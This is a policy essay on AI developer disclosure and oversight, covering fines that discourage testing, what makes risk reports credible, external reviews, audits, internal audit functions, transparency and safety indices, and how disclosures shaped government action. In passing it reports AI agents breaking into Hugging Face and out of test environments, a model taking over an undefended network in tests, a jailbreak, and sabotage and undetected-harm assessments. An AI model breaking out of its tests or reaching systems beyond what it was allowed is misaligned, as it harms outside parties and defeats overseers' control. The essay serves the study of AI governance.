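Suppose there is also a $20,000 fine for selling a model that the developer knows will cause losses of $50,000 or more. Half of the possible test results lead to the fine, so a developer that tests can expect only $50,000, while one that doesn't still gets $60,000. The fine penalizes developers for finding out about the hazard, because they can sell an equally dangerous untested model without being fined.

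*Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic literature, gives the example of a drug company that may run fewer studies of side effects if it must disclose all its findings. Dranove and Jin add that companies may improve whatever they must report and neglect the rest.

California's SB 53 has a mild form of the same problem. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. The law also excuses a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, which is easier to argue if nobody at the company had investigated the risk.

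One remedy is to require developers to run the test as well as disclose its result. If the regulator in the example also fined developers $20,000 for not testing a model, a developer could expect to earn $40,000 without a test and $50,000 with one. But regulators have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. A fixed list of AI tests would go out of date much faster than these rules.

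Another remedy is to make developers pay for harm whether or not they knew about the hazard, as the draft SAFE AI Act would when a model takes unintended actions against outsiders. Not knowing about a hazard would then save them no money, at least for harms they could afford to pay for.

### What makes a claim believable

A claim deserves more belief if some observation could prove it wrong. The British AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview took over an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and anyone with the model and the network could repeat the test. Anthropic also published hashes of documents describing unpublished flaws, so the public will be able to see any mismatch when the documents are released. But Anthropic's verbal risk ratings and its staff survey answers were too vague to be proved wrong.

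Developers should also settle on their methods before they see the results. Anthropic followed up only the survey answers that implied a higher risk, and it loosened its threshold for new weapons before concluding that no model had crossed it. Keeping the same methods also has a drawback, since models now score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's older tests. A company can address this by running the old and new tests side by side and explaining every change. Anthropic announced its new threshold and gave a reason, so readers could at least see that the conclusion depended on the threshold's wording.

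Admissions against a company's interest are easier to believe. Anthropic had little to gain by revealing that 133 million exchanges had gone unfiltered, and neither did OpenAI by revealing that its staff had let a test continue after an alert. But an admission doesn't make a company's other claims more credible, so Anthropic's claim that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk needs its own evidence. The announcement of Mythos Preview doesn't count as an admission against interest, because it also advertised the model.

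Redactions weaken a claim less if an independent reviewer has read the hidden text and can object publicly. When METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR had access to five redacted passages, a draft of an internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Readers could therefore be fairly confident that the redacted passages did not undermine the rating.

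Employees can correct a false report if they can do so without losing their jobs or their shares. A written policy may not be enough to protect them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable in quality but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Whistleblower protection works better against concealment than against confusion, such as OpenAI's failure to connect its early warnings.

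Finally, developers have to expect lying to leave them worse off than telling the truth. Deterrence depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If the state can prove one falsehood in ten, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million amounts to an expected penalty of $100,000. Many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite the threat of losing their certificates. If developers conclude from California's lawsuit that OpenAI would have been better off saying less in August, they will have a reason to disclose less themselves.

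None of the cases meets all six conditions. Protected staff, penalties and admissions mainly help a reader judge whether a company is sincere, but a sincere company can still be badly wrong about its own safeguards. Specific claims and fixed methods help show whether the company is right.

### What each kind of check adds

Outside checks differ in which of these problems they can find:

| | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Speed | Coverage |
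|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Deep on the model, weaker on the places where harm would occur | Everything the company holds, if its teams share it | None | Can begin during training | Hazards that staff think of |
| External review | The company's evidence, plus the reviewer's own | The report, some hidden text and answers to questions | Depends on funding and on who controls publication | Weeks after the company finishes | Mostly what the report discusses |
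| External audit | What auditors find for themselves | Systems, records and staff, within agreed limits | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Weeks or months | The agreed scope, including faults the company has missed |
| Government testing | Comparable results for several developers, sometimes with classified information | Usually the model, seldom the company's records | Needs no fees from developers, but politicians may apply pressure | Can come before release, if the company or the law allows it | Mostly what the model can do |

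External review is good at finding weak reasoning. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's survey without entering the company's systems. Government testing is better for judging whether a model is as capable as its developer says, because officials can run the same tests on competitors' models. An external audit adds most when a company is sincerely mistaken about its own controls. For example, a reviewer of the February report or a government tester with a copy of the model would very probably not have discovered that classifiers were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms.

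Auditors also need a method for assessing risk and a standard for judging the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining three things: a developer's internal incidents, including whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misbehaviour; whether its agents could do serious harm undetected; and how much AI is speeding up its research. This would give auditors common questions, but it does not set a level of risk at which a company should fail the audit.

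Officials could judge an outside evaluator's independence by borrowing from the Future of Life Institute's survey, which asks companies about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to them and its commercial dependence on them. The White House accord does not require companies to publish any of this.

No outside check is fast enough to replace a company's own monitoring. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after their tests resumed. The coverage in Anthropic's August risk report ended on 15 July, and Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

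### Whether publicity makes staff less frank

Staff may investigate less openly if they expect a journalist or an opposing lawyer to read what they write. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, reports that this already happens in cyber insurance. Insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and they hide findings about a failure because those findings could become evidence of negligence. Other companies then cannot learn from the failure. The paper predicts the same in AI unless the law changes the incentives.

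*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) starts from the same worry and argues for more documentation. If records are optional, a developer has a reason to suppress written evidence of dangers, since an engineer's email about a design flaw could later hurt the company in court. The paper proposes requiring developers to keep records that outsiders can examine, so that courts and the public could judge how well each company manages risk.

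The two papers are compatible. Exposure discourages record-keeping most when a company can choose not to keep records, so a duty to investigate and document should come first. Staff could still write "limited success under favourable conditions" instead of "7 of 20", which is a reason to require the numbers as well.

The law can also limit who reads the details and how they use them. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted companies to share general findings widely and to give detailed attack scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested safe harbours, so that companies would report risks early enough for someone to act. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against excessive protection, such as giving a company blanket immunity because it has a certificate. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using a timely, honest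 report as evidence while leaving the company liable for the harm, but victims might then find it harder to prove their case.

Nobody has measured whether lawsuits make AI developers disclose less. OpenAI published its most damaging admissions before California sued. If its next account of a serious incident contains less about what staff knew and when, the lawsuit may be one reason.

### The role of internal audit

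A company can also give staff a way to speak frankly without publishing everything they say. An internal audit team checks a company's controls and reports directly to the board, not to the managers whose work it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that such teams are standard in banks and public companies. The European Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them decide how to organise it.

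Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether dangerous-capability tests and safeguards work. These checks give the most direct evidence, but they go out of date quickly, need scarce specialists and can delay a release. At the system level, auditors check access controls, logs and monitoring in everyday use. At the governance level, they check who can stop a release and whether warnings reach that person. Anthropic's missing classifiers were a system-level failure and OpenAI's handling of the June alert was a governance failure, so better model tests would not have prevented either.

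Internal auditors can see more than outsiders and can work year-round, but they are paid by the company they audit. Outsourcing the audit makes it more independent but exposes more of the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief auditor inside the company and specialists from outside. They also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. Their paper proposes a design based on other industries, and there is little evidence yet of how well it would work at an AI developer.

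An internal auditor also needs someone who will act on the findings. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. The accord's internal teams and board committees could meet this need if the committees have the power to stop a test or a release.

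### How much companies disclose

Three recent sets of ratings suggest that disclosure is patchy, though they measure different things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

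Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Six companies, including Anthropic, did not supply a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the fall reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

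Most companies publish some test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. Companies were also secretive about training data in general. This secrecy matters for safety as well as copyright, because filtering the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

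The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute tries to grade safety itself. In July 2026 its seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

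The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or has good ones but discloses little about them. Some indicators reflect the institute's own views, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The grades are most useful for deciding which companies to question and what to ask them.

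*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written commitments in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which shows that much stronger commitments were possible. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

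In their frameworks, companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide. Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

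All three assessments rely mainly on what companies choose to make public, so none could have uncovered the contractor gap or the June alert. The transparency index also came out before SB 53 took effect, so a new edition is needed to show whether the law has made companies more open.

### Which disclosures changed what governments aim for

Governments often act soon after a disclosure, but that does not prove the disclosure changed their aims. An official's stated reason, or drafts from before and after the disclosure, would be better evidence.

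The clearest link between a finding and a government decision is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, which followed a jailbreak report from Amazon's researchers rather than from the developer. The government lifted the restriction within three weeks, but the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, so the suspension may have begun a broader policy.

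Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview probably helped shape the June executive order, which resembled the company's plan, but the order doesn't cite the model as a reason.

The Hugging Face disclosures gave the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act an example for a bill they had already drafted. In California they led to an investigation and a lawsuit under existing law. Together with Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures, they probably explain why the White House accord covers models that enter technical systems in unintended ways. The link to the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft, is better documented, because Representative Jacobs cited models breaking out of tests when she announced its outline.

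There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic's risk reports or its data on jobs. Representative Trahan added duties on AI that helps build new models in the same month that METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, but no public record connects the two.

Wan and colleagues report that the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose models drew on the 2023 first edition of their index, an outside measurement of what developers had left unpublished. This is the researchers' own account of their influence. Among developers' own assessments, the warning about Mythos Preview is the most likely to have changed a government's goal, but the evidence that it did is still circumstantial.
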